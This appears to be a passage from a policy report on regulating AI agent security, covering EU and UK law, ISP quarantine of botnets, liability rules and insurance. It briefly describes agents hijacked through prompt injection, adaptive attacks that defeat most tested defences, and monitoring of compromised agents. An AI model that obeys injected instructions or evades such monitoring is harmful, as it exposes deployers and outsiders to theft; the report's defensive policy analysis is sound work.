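The simplest secure default required by law concerns passwords in household devices. In 2016, malware called Mirai took over cameras, video recorders and home routers by trying about 60 factory-set combinations of username and password. Manos Antonakakis and colleagues estimated in 2017 that Mirai controlled around 600,000 devices at its peak. Attackers used such devices to flood other people's systems with traffic, and an attack on the internet company Dyn cut many users off from sites such as Twitter and Netflix. A camera's owner lost almost nothing and usually didn't notice, so neither the owner nor the manufacturer had much reason to pay for better security.

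Britain's Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022 requires every consumer device that connects to the internet to have its own password or let the buyer set one. The manufacturer must also provide a contact for reporting flaws and state how long it will supply security updates, though it can choose the period. These rules took effect on April 29, 2024, and breaking them can cost the manufacturer up to £10 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

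No published study appears to have measured whether the ban reduced infections. Such a study would be difficult, because people keep old devices for years and infected cameras abroad can still attack British websites. But an inspector can check a device by opening the box, and printing a different password on each label costs very little.

Few agent protections are so easy to check. The British law also doesn't cover agent software, because it applies to devices and exempts most ordinary computers. An OpenClaw control panel on a rented server could have the password "a" without breaking that law.

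### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires of makers

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) requires most connected hardware and software sold in the EU to come "with a secure by default configuration" and without known exploitable vulnerabilities. Products must also install security updates automatically unless the user opts out, block unauthorised access, expose as few interfaces as possible and process only the data they need. Manufacturers that break these requirements can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of their worldwide turnover.

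Some of the requirements address harm to outsiders. A manufacturer must limit the damage its product does to services on other devices and networks, the kind of damage Mirai caused. The European Union also explains in the Act's preamble that attackers can use an unimportant product to get into a network and then pivot to other systems.

The European Commission published guidance on the Act on July 27, 2026. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), manufacturers must judge risk against a regulatory threshold, whatever their own risk tolerance, commercial strategy or costs. This addresses the externality directly, because if the retailer in the earlier example were a manufacturer, it could not stop at $50,000 of security spending just because it would lose money by spending more. But the Act requires an "appropriate level of cybersecurity" without specifying that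 the retailer must spend $150,000, and nobody has good figures for the outside losses that would help define that level. The guidance is also not binding, so a court could read the Act differently.

Manufacturers have had to report attacks since September 11, 2026. They must send a first warning within 24 hours of learning that an attacker is exploiting a flaw or that a severe incident has occurred, and a fuller notice within 72 hours, according to *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), a factsheet from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The final report on a flaw is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available.

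In the Cline case, Khan's warning in January would not have triggered this duty to report, because he had found a flaw but had no evidence then that anyone was exploiting it. The unauthorised release in February probably would have, if Cline counted as a manufacturer. The duty to fix flaws without delay would have mattered more, but it starts with the Act's other main requirements on December 11, 2027.

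Products already on the market by then have to meet only the reporting duty, unless their makers substantially modify them. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard says an update can count as a substantial modification if it adds an interface that outsiders can reach, or changes how data flows, in a way the original risk assessment didn't foresee. Makers of agents often add tools and connections, so their older products may come under the Act sooner than products that change less often, such as thermostats. Even then, according to Orrick, makers don't have to bring the whole product up to the new standard.

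### Which agents the Act covers

The Act's coverage depends largely on where the software runs. Addleshaw Goddard says, for example, that the Act covers an app installed on a phone but usually not a web application that someone only opens in a browser. Browser extensions are covered. The law firm CMS says the Act leaves out software that a company builds for itself and never sells, such as an insurer's own program for managing claims.

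For agents, these rules would probably work out as follows:

| Agent | Does the Act apply? |
|---|---|
| Paid coding agent installed on a developer's computer | Yes |
| Free open-source agent that nobody makes money from | No, though an organisation that supports it may have lighter duties |
| Support agent that the retailer builds for itself | No |
| Support agent that a contractor builds and installs on the retailer's servers | Yes, but the two companies can agree to weaker defaults |
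| Hosted agent that customers use over the internet | Usually not |

The fourth row follows from an exception for products made to order for a business. The exception makes sense if the buyer bears the risk. With a support agent, however, the retailer and its contractor could agree to drop a protection that mainly benefits the retailer's customers.

The last row matters more, because so many agents are hosted. The thefts from Drift's customers, the largest known case, involved a hosted service that the Act would probably not have covered. DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, notes that such services may instead fall under separate rules for finance or under the NIS2 directive, which regulates how organisations in certain sectors manage their own security.

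The Act covers remote processing if the manufacturer designed it or had it designed, and if the product needs it to perform one of its functions. A company that sells a coding agent powered by its own hosted model may therefore be responsible for both the agent and the model. It is less clear whether a toolmaker that connects to another company's model is responsible for that model, since it had no part in designing it.

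### Prompt injection and the limits of compliance

Read literally, the Act's ban on known exploitable vulnerabilities could prohibit any agent that reads strangers' messages. CMS defines an exploitable vulnerability as a weakness that an adversary could use effectively under practical conditions. Prompt injection seems to fit that definition, every maker knows about it, and nobody can fully remove it.

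The Commission's guidance suggests a less drastic reading. According to Orrick, it allows some risk to remain if the manufacturer has dealt with it sufficiently, but the manufacturer may have to change the product's design, functions or purpose if other measures aren't enough. For example, the maker of an agent that reads email might have to sell it without the power to issue refunds. This would be close to AI Now's advice to keep agents that read untrusted material away from critical systems. Unlike rules that only address security spending, it would also limit what people use agents for.

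It is unclear whether regulators will go this far. Forkast, a news site, argues that the Act covers reports of product flaws, but no comparable framework covers how agents behave. The criticism is fair when an agent does damage without an attacker, but less convincing for prompt injection if regulators treat it as a vulnerability.

A manufacturer could also comply on paper and still sell an insecure agent. Most manufacturers can assess their own products, but outside assessment is more likely for products on a list organized by core function. Browsers and password managers are on the list, but agents in general are not. A browser with a built-in agent could therefore face a stricter assessment than a command-line agent that can delete every file on the computer.

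Self-assessment works well enough for a password on a label, but resistance to prompt injection is much harder to assess. *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents* (Hayum, Egan and Withers, 2026) cites research by Nasr and colleagues on 12 defences that were reported to have stopped almost all attacks in fixed tests. Attackers who adapted to the defences succeeded more than 90% of the time. If the law required only that a product pass a fixed test, an honest manufacturer could comply and still sell a product that a determined attacker would easily defeat.

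The guidance partly addresses this problem. According to Orrick, manufacturers must regularly review whether new threats call for new tests, and can't just repeat the same ones. The Act also sets goals without requiring particular technologies, so it should stay relevant longer than a list of approved tools. But a manufacturer can't tell from these goals how much resistance to prompt injection is enough.

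Users can also switch protections off. The Act requires an easy way to turn off automatic updates and some logging, although both can protect people other than the user. Most of Microsoft's business customers kept its security defaults, but some OpenClaw owners worked around the software's restrictions, which no legal duty on the maker would have prevented.

### What deployers must do

The NIS2 directive, adopted in 2022, requires organisations in sectors such as energy, banking, health and cloud computing to control access, manage risks from suppliers and report serious incidents. It generally covers those with at least 50 staff or more than about €10 million in turnover. When these organisations decide which measures are proportionate, they must consider the social and economic effects of an incident as well as their own losses. The directive has no special rules for AI agents, but a hospital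 that connects one to its patient records has to secure it like its other systems.

The retailer's support agent falls outside NIS2 because the directive covers online marketplaces but not shops that sell their own goods, however large they are. According to the Cyber Resilience Act, NIS2 covers cloud firms of medium size or larger, so a vendor like Context.ai could be too small to be covered.

The strictest duties in the EU's AI Act apply only to "high-risk" uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and critical infrastructure. Providers of these systems must make them resist attempts by outsiders to change their behaviour. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs for at least six months. An agent that handles product complaints isn't normally high-risk.

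The retailer could still take on heavier duties by changing how it uses the agent. Mills (2026) warns in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* that a deployer takes on the provider's obligations if it repurposes someone else's system for a high-risk use. This could happen if the retailer used its support agent to screen job applications.

In 2026, lawmakers postponed the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. The table lists the new dates, taken from *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026), alongside those of the other laws.

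| Date | Law | What applies |
|---|---|---|
| October 17, 2024 | NIS2 | Deadline for member states to pass national laws |
| August 2, 2026 | AI Act | Rules on telling people that they are dealing with AI |
| September 11, 2026 | Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting of exploited flaws and severe incidents |
| December 2, 2027 | AI Act | Duties for most high-risk uses |
| December 11, 2027 | Cyber Resilience Act | Secure defaults and other main duties |
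| August 2028 | AI Act | Remaining high-risk duties |

*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, by the legal scholar Raposo (2026), argues that the AI Act requires too much of high-risk systems and that the changes mostly provided more time. The reporting rules may change too. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on October 21 that member states had agreed on a negotiating position for simplifying them, but it is not yet law.

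Europe's data protection law, the GDPR, applies to the retailer if it sells to people in the EU. It requires companies to match their security to the risk to the people whose data they hold, and by default to process only the data they need for each purpose. Limiting the agent to one order per lookup would be an obvious way to comply. The GDPR gives much less protection to a supplier whose systems are attacked through the agent. Regulators also tend to examine a company's settings only after a breach or complaint, so a deployer may still gamble on not being caught.

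### What small firms would pay

Security rules are expensive for small firms because much of the work costs the same at any size. *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports a Commission estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 per system for certain high-risk uses. The higher figure is 4% of turnover for a company that takes in €1 million a year, but 0.04% for one that takes in €100 million.

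The EU has responded partly by asking less of small organisations. ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, an article from an AI research project, notes that the 2026 changes simplify their obligations, and most small organisations fall outside NIS2. This saves them money, but a company's size is a poor guide to the harm it could cause. A firm with ten employees might hold access tokens for hundreds of customers, while a factory with 500 workers might use an agent only to search its own manuals. A single minimum for all firms would also ignore such differences in potential harm.

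A better threshold would be the number of outsiders whose records or accounts an agent can reach. Regulators would find this harder to check than the number of employees, and a deployer may not know it. Regulators could start with vendors that store other companies' tokens, since those vendors at least know how many customers they have.

Where one default suits nearly everyone, placing the duty on the maker avoids most of this burden, since €40,400 spread over 5,000 deployers is about €8 each. The law still has to cover choices only deployers can make, such as which records an agent may read.

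### Internet providers and infected customers

Intermediaries may be able to reach deployers who ignore their duties or don't know about them. The best evidence comes from botnets, which are networks of infected machines that criminals control remotely. Most spam came from infected computers, so in a 2010 study for the OECD, Michel van Eeten and colleagues used the addresses of machines that had sent spam to identify their internet providers. About 50 providers, out of tens of thousands, accounted for around half of all the infected machines.

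Most of these 50 providers were large, well-known companies. Bigger providers have more infected customers, but the number also varied widely among providers of similar size, which suggests that their own practices mattered. A regulator could deal with 50 companies far more easily than with millions of computer owners.

Internet providers have some reason to act without a law. Van Eeten and Johannes Bauer found in interviews for a 2008 OECD report that networks sometimes block email from a provider with many infected machines. Blocking hurts all of that provider's customers, so the provider bears part of the harm that would otherwise fall on outsiders. But contacting infected customers takes staff time, and some customers may leave.

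How an internet provider contacts customers with infected devices makes a large difference to whether they clean them. In a 2019 study, Orçun Çetin, van Eeten and colleagues worked with a provider that had 220 customers with Mirai infections. The provider quarantined some of them, leaving them able to reach little more than a page explaining how to clean their devices. It emailed others and told a third group nothing. Within 14 days, 92% of the quarantined customers had got rid of the infection, while emailing customers worked no better than telling them nothing.

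The 92% cleanup rate overstates the benefit of quarantine, because between 58% and 74% of infections also disappeared among customers who were never notified. Restarting a device removes Mirai, so some of them probably cleared it by accident. Quarantine therefore added roughly 18 to 34 percentage points. Still, the study gives reason to doubt laws that only require companies to send notices.

### Could a host quarantine an agent?

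A cloud host could do much the same for exposed agents. It can scan its own addresses for control panels and model servers that don't require a login, as security companies already do from outside. Restarting an agent doesn't close its panel, so fewer of these problems would go away by themselves than with Mirai, and intervention could achieve more.

Compromised agents are harder to find than exposed ones. Hayum and colleagues at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, argue that hosts can see useful signs such as sudden increases in requests and unusual data transfers. They note that Google and Microsoft already offer monitoring for agents on their own platforms. A host might well notice the retailer's agent sending out a hundred customer records at once, but an attacker who took one record at a time would look much more like an ordinary customer.

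Disconnecting an agent can also do damage. If the host disconnected the support agent by mistake, the retailer's customers would get no answers and the retailer could lose sales. The host could limit this by closing only the exposed panel and leaving the agent running. It could also give the owner two weeks to fix a bad setting, as Microsoft did with its security defaults, and act immediately only if the agent was already attacking somebody.

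Model providers receive the text that goes into the model, so they could notice the same malicious instructions reaching many customers on one day, which no single retailer could see. They can also block stolen keys, as Anthropic and Google did after the OpenCode breach. But they usually can't tell whether a customer's control panel is open to the internet.

Privacy promises may prevent model providers from keeping this evidence. Some business customers want "zero data retention", under which the provider doesn't store the model's inputs or outputs. Hayum and colleagues propose voluntary guidelines for keeping records of agents' behaviour for a minimum period, such as 30 days, with strict limits on who can see them. The records would help investigators, but attackers could also steal them.

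Cloud hosts and model providers can do little about a model that runs on its owner's computer. That leaves internet providers, which could spot an unprotected server from outside but would know little about what its agent was doing.

A legal duty on hosts would be cheapest to enforce if exposed agents cluster on certain companies' networks, as infected computers did. Researchers could check this by grouping the addresses from the OpenClaw scans by hosting company. The duty should probably cover only obvious exposures and credible reports of attacks, because requiring hosts to find every compromised agent would give them a strong reason to inspect all their customers' traffic.

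### Advice and proposals in the United States

The United States has no federal equivalent of the Cyber Resilience Act, and its policy on agent security relies mostly on advice. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, showed that attackers could hijack agents and make them run harmful code, copy files from cloud storage and send phishing emails. It asked for evidence on agent security in January 2026 and runs an initiative on agent standards. Its standards are voluntary, as is the advice on careful adoption that American cyber agencies wrote with the Australian Signals Directorate. Such advice can correct a deployer that misjudges its own risk, but it doesn't make the deployer pay for anyone else's losses.

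In their response to CAISI, Hayum and colleagues don't expect most users to secure agents by hand, so they want developers to build in good default settings. These include rules for when an agent must ask for approval, because an agent that takes 50 actions and submits only three for approval gives just the appearance of oversight. They also want CAISI to help develop a shared list of warning signs, so that hosts and developers look for the same behaviour, and a way for agents to prove who built them. This proof would help a warehouse company decide which agents to deal with, but it wouldn't show whether an attacker had taken over a trusted one.

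The America First Policy Institute, another think tank, suggests that Congress impose minimum security standards on all large AI developers (Crovitz, Salvador and Mahmood, *Accelerating AI Agent Adoption Through Improved Security*). The standards would cover staff, data centres and training data, mainly to stop attackers from sabotaging a model during training. For companies that deploy agents, the brief proposes only voluntary guidance from CAISI, matched to the stakes.

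This division follows from the brief's aim of speeding up adoption. The brief treats insecurity mainly as something that discourages companies and agencies from using agents, and a company deterred by insecurity has its own reasons to follow good advice. But people outside the company don't benefit in the same way when it adopts agents, and the brief gives them no protection of their own.

Crovitz and colleagues recognise that competition can discourage security. An AI developer that pays for strong protections on its own agents has less to spend on keeping up with rivals. The same could be true of retailers that compete on price. A legal minimum would impose the cost on all of them at once.

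The brief also recommends using government contracts to raise standards. The 2026 defence authorisation law already requires the Pentagon to develop a security framework for the AI it uses, which could lead to requirements for its suppliers. If a supplier sold the same product to everyone, its other customers would get the safer version too, though they could still give their agents more access than the job required.

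## Can liability and insurance make deployers pay for outside harm?

Unlike a law that requires particular safeguards, liability lets the deployer choose its own and makes it pay for the harm that follows. Regulators then don't need to know which measures work. If the retailer had to repay the full $1.2 million that a breach costs outsiders, it would treat that loss like its own $400,000 loss and spend $150,000 on security, the best amount for the retailer and outsiders combined.

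### The priced liability wedge

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, call this charge the "priced liability wedge". It is the amount, ℓ, that each unit of unchecked risk costs the firm through damages, insurance premiums, fines or lost reputation. The firm chooses a verification budget, B, for checking its agents' work, and tries to make this sum as small as possible:

C(B) + ℓ × (1 − τ) × (1 − s(B)) × L

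C(B) is the cost of checking, L is the amount of agent labour the firm deploys, and s(B) is the share of that work the firm can reliably verify. τ, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the agents follow human intentions. The best budget is larger when ℓ is higher or the firm deploys more agents, and smaller when its agents are better aligned.

As ℓ nears zero, the budget falls to the minimum feasible level, and firms deploy agents widely in work that nobody can afford to check. Catalini and colleagues call this the central market failure of an economy run by agents. Their paper is theoretical, presents no data, and mostly concerns agents that go wrong without an attacker. The budget also collapses only if the firm has almost nothing of its own at stake. The retailer would still spend $50,000 with no liability, because a thief would be stealing refunds from the retailer itself.

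The table applies the idea to the retailer, using the same costs and risks as before.

| Share of outsiders' loss the retailer expects to pay | Security spending | Breach probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $50,000 | 25% |
| 10% | $64,000 | 22% |
| 25% | $82,000 | 19% |
| 50% | $108,000 | 16% |
| 100% | $150,000 | 12.5% |

Even weak liability helps, since making the retailer pay for the first quarter of outside harm produces about a third of the extra security spending that full liability would. But the share it pays can easily be very low. If one victim in five wins compensation, and it covers half of what they lost, the retailer expects to pay for only 10% of the harm.

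### Proving which firm caused the loss

To sue in an American federal court, someone whose data was stolen must first show a concrete injury, as part of a requirement called standing. Courts are "all over the map" on when a breach is enough, according to a Georgia State University academic quoted in *Hackers hit Coca-Cola and Chick-fil-A. Now come the data breach lawsuits* (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026).

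Two data breach suits in Georgia had different outcomes in 2026. In January, a judge found that employees of a container manufacturer had adequately alleged an injury, though only one of their four claims survived, according to Grande (2026), in *Container Co. Must Face Trimmed Suit Over 2023 Data Breach*. In April, another Georgia court dismissed a suit over a breach at a cryptocurrency ATM operator that affected about 26,000 people. Thieves had allegedly taken driver's licence numbers, and the company allegedly waited more than a year before it began telling customers. The court considered the risk of identity theft too speculative, according to Orrick's *Court rules ‘speculative’ identity theft risk insufficient for standing* (2026).

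Plaintiffs who have standing must still connect their loss to the breach. In May 2026, a Michigan court found that former employees of a staffing company had standing to sue after criminals put their data on the dark web, but it dismissed their claims for lack of causation, according to Inside Class Actions' *Standing Found, but Negligence Fails* (2026). The employees may be able to try again with better allegations.

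A suit can also fail because it was filed too early. Criminals attacked MOVEit, a file-transfer tool, in May 2023 and published stolen data that August. In February 2026 a judge dismissed every suit filed before the publication date, because those plaintiffs couldn't plausibly have connected any harm to the breach when they filed (Bloomberg Law, *Judge Tosses All MOVEit Suits Filed Before Cl0p Published Data*, 2026).

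The problem gets worse when several firms have leaked the same information. Suppose a fraudster uses an address that leaked from three companies, each equally likely to be the source. A civil court normally holds a defendant liable only if it more likely than not caused the loss. Each company's chance is one in three, so none pays, and none has a reason to spend more on security. Charging each a third of the loss would restore the incentive. California's Supreme Court allowed something similar in 1980 for makers of the drug DES, when plaintiffs couldn't tell whose pills had injured them, but courts seldom extend the idea.

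### The lawsuits after the Drift thefts

The thefts through Salesloft's Drift agent are a good test of liability because the people in the stolen records were often several companies away from the failure. Caulder (2025), in *Salesloft, AppFolio Face Class Action Over Data Breach*, describes a suit in a Georgia federal court on behalf of more than 72,000 people who had dealt with real-estate companies that used AppFolio's software. AppFolio, in turn, used Salesloft. AppFolio's notice to Iowa's attorney general confirms that the Salesloft incident exposed its customer records in August 2025.

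The plaintiffs sued both companies, so they do not have to guess which one a court will blame. More than a year after the thefts, no published ruling appears to have settled whether either must pay, so other deployers can learn little from the suit about what a similar failure would cost them.

Most of the better-known suits against Salesforce and its customers concern other thefts in 2025, in which criminals tricked customers' employees into giving them access. Security Boulevard's *Salesforce Faces Lawsuits Over Compromises of Third-Party Apps* (2025) counted at least 14 suits against Salesforce in September 2025. Some plaintiffs wanted one court to handle the cases against Salesforce and all its customers. The Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation refused, because each breach depended on what one customer's employees did and what procedures that customer had (*Transfer Order and Order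 Denying Transfer*, 2025). Most of the complaints didn't mention Salesforce. The panel did combine the suits against the credit bureau TransUnion, which all arose from one breach.

A California judge then merged 13 suits against Salesforce in January 2026, according to the Daily Journal's *Judge consolidates Salesforce data breach class actions in Northern California* (2026). Salesforce asked the court in May to dismiss the combined case, and a hearing is set for October 29, according to the docket for *In Re Salesforce Customers Security Incident Litigation* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California).

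Plaintiffs dropped other cases, including five against Dior (Bloomberg Law's *Christian Dior Escapes Class Suits Over Salesforce Data Breach* (2025)) and one against Air France (Bloomberg Law's *Air France Customers Drop Lawsuit Over Salesforce Data Breach* (2025)). A withdrawal doesn't show whether the claim was weak or the parties settled privately.

A provider's security advice can become evidence against a customer that ignored it. *Salesforce Data Breach Was ‘Highly Preventable’, Louis Vuitton Lawsuit Claims* (Martin, 2026) describes a complaint that Louis Vuitton failed to take five precautions Salesforce had recommended two months before the attacks began. These are allegations, but they suggest how a court might use published guidance on securing agents.

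Older cases offer some support for suing both vendor and deployer. In the MOVEit litigation, a judge let negligence claims proceed against the software's maker and four groups of companies that used it (Grande, *MOVEit Data Breach MDL Advances With Slimmed Frame*, 2025). The judge found it plausible that direct users of the tool had failed to take reasonable care of people's data, according to Hagens Berman, a law firm in the case (*Court Responds to Defendants' Requests to Dismiss Bellwether Complaint*, 2025). A deployer therefore can't assume it will escape a suit just because the flaw was in someone else's product.

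Assigning security duties to customers may not protect a provider from negligence claims either. Snowflake had made its customers responsible for multi-factor login, but a court let parents and students in Los Angeles proceed with negligence claims against the company (Bloomberg Law's *Snowflake Loses Two More Bids to Dismiss Data Breach Plaintiffs* (2025)).

Plaintiffs who survive a motion to dismiss can still recover very little. In a suit over a breach at the software vendor Accellion, the judge limited the class to nominal damages, a token sum awarded for a wrong regardless of the size of the loss. Law360's *Accellion Defeats Bid To Expand Classes In Data Breach Suit* reports that a new damages expert didn't change the judge's mind. At a dollar each, 72,000 people would receive $72,000 in total, probably less than either side's legal fees.

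### Financial losses, contract terms and empty pockets

A supplier that spends a week replacing credentials has lost money, but its staff and property are unharmed. Courts in many places restrict negligence claims for such purely financial losses, partly because one mistake can cost an almost unlimited number of people money. In 2018 a US appeals court rejected claims by banks that had reissued cards and repaid customers after a breach at the grocery chain Schnucks, saying the banks should look to the contracts that governed the card system. The same year, Pennsylvania's Supreme Court allowed hospital employees to sue their employer over stolen data, although their losses were purely financial. Whether the warehouse company that trusts the retailer's agent has a good claim could therefore depend on the state.

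Contracts can narrow the claims that remain. Software vendors often cap what they owe a customer at a year's fees and exclude indirect losses. Under such a cap, a deployer that pays $30,000 a year for an agent and loses $200,000 through the vendor's mistake would bear $170,000 of the loss. Consumer contracts often require private arbitration, which can prevent customers from bringing a joint case. A lawyer quoted by The Atlanta Journal-Constitution expected the companies in the Atlanta cases to try to force arbitration. The person who once received a gift from the shop agreed to none of these terms and usually isn't bound by them, but has to persuade a court that the shop owed them a duty of care.

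A deployer may also have too little money to pay for the harm it causes. If the retailer has only $600,000 and a breach uses up $400,000, at most $200,000 is left for outsiders, so even a perfect liability rule would raise its security spending only to about $72,000. Lawyers sometimes pursue a richer company behind the one that failed. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendant Bain Capital’s Motion* allowed part of a case against the investment firm Bain Capital to proceed over a breach at PowerSchool, which makes software for schools. Most small shops have no such backer. Catalini and colleagues suggest mandatory liability insurance and capital requirements that rise with risk, which would ensure that somebody could pay.

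### What the EU's revised product liability law covers

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive removes several of these obstacles, but only for some kinds of harm. Member states must put it into national law by December 9, 2026, and it applies to products that reach the market or enter service after that date. An injured person must show that a product was defective and caused the damage, but not that its maker was careless.

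The directive treats software as a product even when customers only use it over the internet, so it covers the hosted agents that mostly fall outside the Cyber Resilience Act. A manufacturer is anyone who has a product made, sells one under their own name, or develops one, even for their own use. That probably includes a retailer that builds its own support agent. The maker of a defective component, such as the model, can also be liable, and so can a company that substantially modifies a finished product. Free software developed outside any commercial activity is exempt.

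Several provisions suit agents well. When more than one company is liable for the same damage, the victim can claim all of it from any of them. A maker can't exclude its liability by contract, or reduce it because a criminal exploited the flaw. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the company refuses or if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage. Makers can escape liability for defects that nobody could have discovered when they sold the product, but prompt injection is already well known. Makers can still argue that the agent was as safe as people were entitled to expect.

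The difficulty is the short list of losses that count.

| Loss from a compromised agent | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| Physical injury or medically recognised psychological harm | Yes |
| A customer's deleted family photos | Yes |
| Damage to a laptop used for both home and work | Yes |
| Work files deleted from that laptop | No |
| Savings a fraudster tricks a customer into sending | No |
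| A leaked address or order history | No, not by itself |
| A supplier's investigation costs and lost sales | No |

Businesses can't claim because the directive compensates only individual people. According to its preamble, the directive excludes professional data to avoid an excessive number of lawsuits. Companies can also bargain over losses in their contracts, but that doesn't help a firm that has no contract with the deployer. Almost none of the known losses from the Drift thefts would qualify, since they consisted of leaked records and employees' time.

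People whose data leaks have a better claim under the GDPR than under American law. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 that a well-founded fear of misuse can count as damage, and that the company has to prove its security was appropriate. Many American claims fail because the plaintiff bears that burden of proof. Compensation under the GDPR for fear alone is likely to be small, though.

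### Strict liability, negligence or a safe harbour

Strict liability makes a deployer pay for the harm its agent causes, however careful it was. Negligence makes it pay only if it failed to take reasonable care. Under a well-known American test, a firm is negligent if it omits a precaution that costs less than the expected harm it would prevent. The retailer's extra $100,000 of security would save outsiders $150,000, so leaving it out would be negligent. A safe harbour protects a firm from some or all liability if it meets a standard written in advance. Ohio has offered one since 2018 to companies that follow a recognised cybersecurity framework, and Texas shields small businesses that do so from punitive damages.

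Choi's financial-services example can show how these rules would affect precautions and the number of agents in use. In that example, the best defence was 1.24 per unit of AI deployed. The last column shows profit before any compensation.

| Rule | Defence per unit | Deployment | Profit minus outsiders' loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | 0.58 | 1.84 | −1.22 |
| Safe harbour with a standard of 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.81 | −0.88 |
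| Strict liability, victims recover a tenth | 0.66 | 1.68 | −0.87 |
| Negligence with a standard of 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.65 | −0.49 |
| Strict liability, victims recover everything | 1.24 | 0.53 | 0.14 |

Only full strict liability leads firms to choose the right levels of both defence and deployment. Negligence works like a rule that regulates only defence, because a firm that takes care pays outsiders nothing and so still deploys too much AI. The legal economist Steven Shavell described this weakness in 1980, using activities such as driving. Careful drivers still cause accidents, and negligence gives them no reason to drive less.

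But victims rarely recover all their losses, and partial recovery weakens strict liability much more than negligence. Under strict liability, the firm's incentive to take care shrinks with every dollar that victims fail to recover. Under negligence, complying with the standard removes the firm's liability entirely, so in this example the firm would comply as long as failing to do so would cost it more than an eighth of outsiders' losses. Below one-eighth, it would ignore the standard and behave as it would under strict liability. Given how the breach suits have gone, a clear standard of care may achieve more in practice than a strict rule that looks better in theory.

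A safe harbour gives certainty to small deployers that can't predict what a court would call reasonable. It also gives deployers no reason to do more than the standard requires. For agents, the standard could become outdated within months, and companies that sell AI might help to write it. A legislature could reduce these risks by giving the protection an expiry date, or by capping damages for compliant deployers instead of eliminating them. A safe harbour would work best for measures that an auditor can check, such as short-lived tokens, and worst for resistance to prompt injection.

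Strict liability gives victims less reason to take their own precautions against harm. For example, a supplier that always gets its money back has less reason to limit what a partner's agent can request. Courts can counter this by reducing compensation for victims who were careless.

### How premiums could reward hardening

A deployer that faces liability will often insure against it. If the retailer were fully liable, an insurer covering outsiders' losses would expect to pay $300,000 a year when the retailer spends $50,000 on security, and $150,000 a year when it spends $150,000. Ignoring the insurer's overheads, the retailer could spend another $100,000 on security and cut its premium by $150,000.

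This works only if the insurer can tell which shops have better security. If it charged every shop $300,000, the retailer couldn't lower its premium by improving its security and would go back to spending $50,000. Insurance also can't replace liability. Insurers base premiums on the claims they expect to pay, so if the law doesn't require compensation for a stranger's leaked address, premiums won't reflect that harm.

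Insurers have changed customers' behaviour before. After ransomware claims rose in 2020 and 2021, many began to require multi-factor login before they would sell or renew a policy. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar approach for agents. Insurers would base prices on an agent's safeguards and its scores in security tests, require regular attacks by hired testers, and work with model providers to monitor customers' controls. The paper's contributors include staff of several insurers and of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which would benefit from a larger market for AI insurance.

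Test scores would help an insurer distinguish between models, but a fixed test would be a poor guide to how they withstand real attacks, as it is in product regulation. Checking whether refunds are capped or access tokens expire would be cheaper and harder to game.

### What insurers will cover now

Much of the risk from agents currently falls under what insurers call silent coverage, meaning older cyber, professional and general liability policies that neither mention AI nor exclude it. Deployers pay nothing extra for adding an agent, so their premiums give them no reason to secure it. Trout and colleagues report that nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, while only one in five businesses reported a mature system for governing autonomous agents. The surveys asked different people about different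 standards, so the gap is only suggestive.

Insurers have started to replace this silence with explicit terms, which vary widely.

| Insurer or form | Term | Likely effect on a deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Verisk's standard general liability forms, from January 2026 | Optional exclusion for injury or damage arising from generative AI | No cover if an agent's output hurts someone |
| W. R. Berkley | "Absolute" AI exclusion for some management and professional liability policies | Very little AI-related cover under those policies |
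| Coalition, since 2024 | Cyber cover extended to security failures caused by AI | Some breaches involving an agent are covered |

An insurance exclusion gives a solvent deployer a stronger reason to be careful or to use fewer agents, but it leaves victims with no insurer to turn to if the deployer can't pay. Trout and colleagues treat hesitation to adopt AI as a problem, citing a survey in which 60% of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed adoption because of possible errors. But Choi's example suggests that some hesitation could benefit everyone.

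Insurers are cautious partly because they have little loss data. They normally predict future claims from past ones, but a three-year record would describe AI agents that no longer exist. Trout and colleagues note that the length of task an agent can complete has been doubling roughly every four months. They want insurers to pool their incident data, as American anaesthetists did with malpractice claims, and governments to require disclosure of severe AI incidents. Pooled records would also help researchers estimate the outside cost, although they would omit any loss for which nobody could claim.

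Correlated failure is harder to fix. Three model providers account for more than 80% of deployments, according to a figure cited by Trout and colleagues. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 deployers, each with a 5% annual chance of a $1 million claim. It expects to pay $50 million a year, or $50,000 per customer. If the claims are independent, they will total more than $70 million in fewer than one year in 200. If they all depend on one flaw in a shared model, there is a 5% chance each year that the insurer will owe $1 billion. If each dollar held in reserve costs the insurer eight cents a year, keeping the $950 million beyond expected claims available would cost $76 million and raise the premium to about $126,000. Most of that premium would pay for the shared model's risk, which a single deployer can do little to reduce.

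Trout and colleagues therefore advise insurers to exclude losses from failures at upstream model providers for now. They think insurers could offer policies with limits in the billions by 2030 if the industry cooperates, with the help of catastrophe bonds, a mutual insurer for model developers and government support for the largest losses. The exclusion could lead to disputes over the support agent. If its model obeys a malicious email, the insurer could call that an excluded model failure, while the retailer could blame its own decision to give the agent too much access. Disputes about cyber cover already reach the courts. One company sued its insurer for refusing to defend it against class actions over a 2024 breach, and the two sides agreed to end the case in September 2026, according to Mealey's *Federal Court Clerk Enters Dismissal In Data Breach Coverage Suit* (2026).

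### How card networks moved fraud losses

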